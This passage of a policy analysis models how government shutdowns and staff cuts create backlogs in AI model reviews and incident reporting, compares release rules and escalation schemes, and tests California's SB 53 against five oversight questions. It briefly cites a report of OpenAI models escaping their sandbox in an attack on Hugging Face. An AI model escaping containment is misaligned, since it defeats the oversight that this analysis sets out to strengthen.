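Apart from the 43 days, the numbers in this example are illustrative. An office has 18 testers and, at the same 60 tester-days a review as in the earlier example, can finish six reviews a month. Developers submit five models a month. Two formulas describe what a closure does:

backlog = arrivals × length of closure

time to clear = backlog ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

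The closure lasts 1.43 months, so about seven models are waiting when staff return. The office has room for only one extra review a month, so clearing them takes about seven months.

That result depends heavily on the office's spare capacity. An office that could finish seven reviews a month would clear the backlog in less than four months. An office that could finish only five, the same number that arrive each month, would never clear it, and every later model would wait an extra 43 days. Borrowed testers would help, but it would take about eight of them working full time to clear the backlog in two months.

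Now suppose the office stays open, but six of its 18 testers resign and a hiring freeze keeps their posts empty. The office can then finish only four reviews a month, and the backlog grows by one review every month.

| Time since the start | Models waiting after a 43-day closure | Models waiting after a one-third staff cut |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 7 | 1 |
| 3 months | 6 | 3 |
| 6 months | 3 | 6 |
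| 9 months | 0 | 9 |
| 12 months | 0 | 12 |

The staff cut creates a small backlog at first, but it exceeds the shutdown's after a little more than four months. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output with limited staff, calculates backlogs the same way. Each period's backlog is the previous one plus new work minus capacity, and never less than zero. The paper also uses Little's law, a standard result about queues, which gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the rate at which work gets done. After a year of the staff cut, a new model would wait three months (12 ÷ 4), and after two years, six months.

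A real backlog would grow less steadily, because releases come in bursts and developers would probably submit fewer models once the wait was longer than a model's commercial life. Some might submit unfinished models to keep a place in the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes giving each submitter an allowance and attaching a cost to anything beyond it, which would at least stop one company from filling the queue.

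### Both shocks under the four release rules

Suppose the law gives the office 30 days to answer, and staff review the models in the order they arrive. The separate calculation made earlier covers whether a hold is worthwhile.

If silence counts as permission, about two models go out unreviewed, because models submitted in the first 13 days of the closure reach their deadline while the office is still shut. Staff can review the rest in time, but at first only barely, and that kind of pressure seems to have produced rushed drug approvals. In a 75-day closure, like Homeland Security's in the spring of 2026, seven or eight models would go out unreviewed. After the staff cut, every review still meets its deadline for about four months. From then on, the office misses the deadline for one model in five, or 12 a year, with no signal that this has begun.

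Under a strict hold, no model is released without review in either the shutdown or the staff cut. The shutdown delays about 43 models, seven that arrive during it and about 36 that arrive in the following seven months. The first seven lose about 280 days in total and the later 36 about 640, so most of the delay for developers comes after the shutdown ends.

Stopping the clock keeps all seven models off the market during the closure, but their deadlines all fall on the same day, 30 days after the office reopens. Staff can finish only six reviews by then, so about one model still goes out unreviewed. A better clause would extend each deadline by the full 43 days, whatever day the model arrived, so that the deadlines spread out. Staff would then have just enough time to finish every review if they worked in order of deadline. The staff cut never triggers the pause, so 12 models a year go out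 unreviewed under either clause.

If models get a limited release after 30 days, about 13 of them spend up to 13 days with a small group of users before staff finish the review. After the staff cut, limited release gradually becomes normal. A model submitted a year after the cut would spend two months of its three-month wait in limited release.

| Rule | 43-day closure | One-third staff cut | Who has a reason to end the gap |
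|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the deadline | 2 models unreviewed; others wait up to 30 days | 12 a year unreviewed, from about the fifth month; others wait about 30 days | Hardly anyone with influence |
| Hold until a decision | None unreviewed; waits of up to 43 days | None unreviewed; wait of 3 months after a year | Developers and their customers |
| Stop the clock while closed | 1 unreviewed; others wait up to 43 days | Same as release at the deadline | Developers during a closure, hardly anyone after a cut |
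| Limited release | No full release without review; 13 limited releases | Most models start with a limited release | Developers, but less urgently |

The last column is a guess about politics that past experience only partly supports. Chemical companies had good reason to want faster reviews after 2016, yet the EPA still missed most of its 90-day deadlines. Patent applicants also face delays, and *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) gives the US patent office's backlog as 793,824 unexamined applications in fiscal 2024. Under a hold, a developer that released its best model just before the closure also benefits from its rivals' delay. A hold gives some people a reason to want the office repaired, but they may not be strong or united enough to get it done.

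### Incident reports with and without escalation

The same arithmetic has different consequences for incident reports. Suppose an office receives 20 reports a month, two of them serious, and can fully process 24. A 43-day closure leaves about 29 unread, including about three serious ones, and clearing the backlog takes seven months. If staff worked in order of arrival, a serious report that came in on the day of reopening would wait five weeks. If they first spent 15 minutes sorting each report, they would find the serious ones within a day.

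Sorting also helps an office that has lost a third of its staff. The office can handle 16 reports a month, which is plenty for the two serious ones, so it falls behind only on routine reports, by about 48 a year. Sorting doesn't help during a closure, however, because nobody is there to do it.

Automatic escalation matters most then. Under the scheme described earlier, a second office gets an alert after 72 hours without a decision, and after another 72 hours the developer must restrict the feature that caused the incident.

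| | Without escalation | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 43-day closure, 3 serious reports | Average wait of three weeks, up to six | Somebody decides, or the developer restricts the feature, within six days |
| Staff cut, 24 serious reports a year, read in order of arrival | Wait of three months by the end of the year | Six days at most, with the second office handling nearly all of them |

Six days is still too slow for some incidents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. Escalation limits harm that continues for weeks, but fast attacks require a developer that monitors its own systems and has a duty to contain the damage at once.

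The second office can also run short of staff. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that an alternative route needs enough capacity of its own, or a second queue forms there. If the second office can handle one serious report a month and receives two, the backlog has only moved there. Still, a steady run of escalations while the first office is formally open shows that it is short of staff, which its managers might otherwise prefer not to announce. Escalation also gives developers a reason to want somebody reading the reports, since their features may be switched off.

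### Practising the handover

FEMA (2018) divides continuity work into four phases: readiness, activation, operations and reconstitution (the return to normal). A shutdown fits this sequence reasonably well, since it begins and ends on known dates. A staff cut has no activation phase, because no single event starts it. A law therefore has to define a trigger, such as a published number of testers below which the back-up arrangements begin.

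Readiness includes deciding who takes over. According to an HSToday interview about FEMA's circular, an order of succession lists the posts that take over a leadership role, in sequence, while a written delegation of authority gives someone the legal power to act for specified purposes. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive*, which sets requirements for federal agencies, covers both. An AI office would also need to check that its list includes successors who would be at work, since someone on furlough cannot take over. It would need to check the legal authority of any outside stand-in, such as a state office or a private evaluator, which would probably have to come from a statute because an agency head cannot simply grant it in a memo.

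The exercise need not be expensive. Once a year, someone could send a dummy report of a serious incident on a Friday evening and time how long a named person takes to record a decision. The office could also work for a day without a third of its staff, chosen at random, and see which tests it could no longer run. Random selection is better because managers would otherwise be tempted to keep the only biological weapons specialist at work.

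### Five questions for any regime

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the policies of seven countries and the EU based on their official texts. One criterion is whether the responsible institutions can carry out their commitments, but the scores do not measure how well enforcement works. The questions below are narrower, and a reader should answer each one twice, once for a shutdown and once for a permanent staff cut.

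1. What does silence mean? If the office does not answer, may the activity go ahead, and at what scale?
2. Who finds out? Does anybody outside the office learn that a duty has stopped or that a report is unread?
3. What keeps running without the office's staff?
4. Who stands in, and do they have the legal power, access and money to act?
5. What do staff have to check afterwards, and will the evidence still exist?

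### SB 53 under the five questions

California's frontier AI law lets developers release a model without waiting for a response from the state. The text that the California Legislature passed requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. A large developer's report must include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In the worked example, all five models a month would be released without a state review, whether the office was fully staffed, closed or short of a third of its staff.

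Few people would find out if a report went unread. The state's emergency office and the Attorney General "may" pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to. Some events never reach the state. The Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

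Much of the oversight does keep running, because SB 53 puts most of the work on developers. They must still follow their published safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if they are large, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state's part is more fragile. The intake page for Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* suggests that a cybersecurity unit of the emergency office receives these reports. That unit would probably be busiest during a large cyberattack, when an AI incident report might be most urgent. A wildfire could also draw staff away from AI reports, even if the budget passed and no one resigned.

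Few people are likely to be involved. An earlier draft would have sent reports to California's Department of Justice. According to a fiscal analysis prepared for the state legislature, the continuing cost under that draft would have been about $2 million a year for outside consultants and eight staff, who would also have handled investigations and enforcement. Losing three of the eight would cut the staff by more than a third.

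If the emergency office does not read the reports, SB 53 does not require any other office to do so, including the Attorney General's, which can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars cities and counties from adopting new rules of their own on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Los Angeles or San Francisco could not fill the gap.

The law requires little checking afterwards. The emergency office's yearly summary of incident reports and the Attorney General's yearly summary of whistleblower reports both leave out reports that nobody has read. Each year the Department of Technology must consider whether the law's definitions are out of date, but not whether enough people are reading the reports. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but the law does not require them to keep the logs or the model involved in an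 incident.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. If the yearly summary gave the number of reports received next to the number reviewed, readers could see the backlog. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, treats how the state sorts incident information as an open choice. The emergency office could therefore probably add receipts, a timer and an alert to a second official without new legislation. Forcing a developer to restrict a feature would need a new law. Finding qualified people to read the reports may be harder than either. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the emergency office, while others involved in it have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

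In November 2026 California proposed going further, with mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Mandatory testing would create a review that could become backlogged, so legislators would have to choose a default rule for the first time. An official would have to be on duty to use the shutdown power. Companies would also have to prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their own models, and the state could require them to carry out those plans when specified events occur, without waiting for an order.
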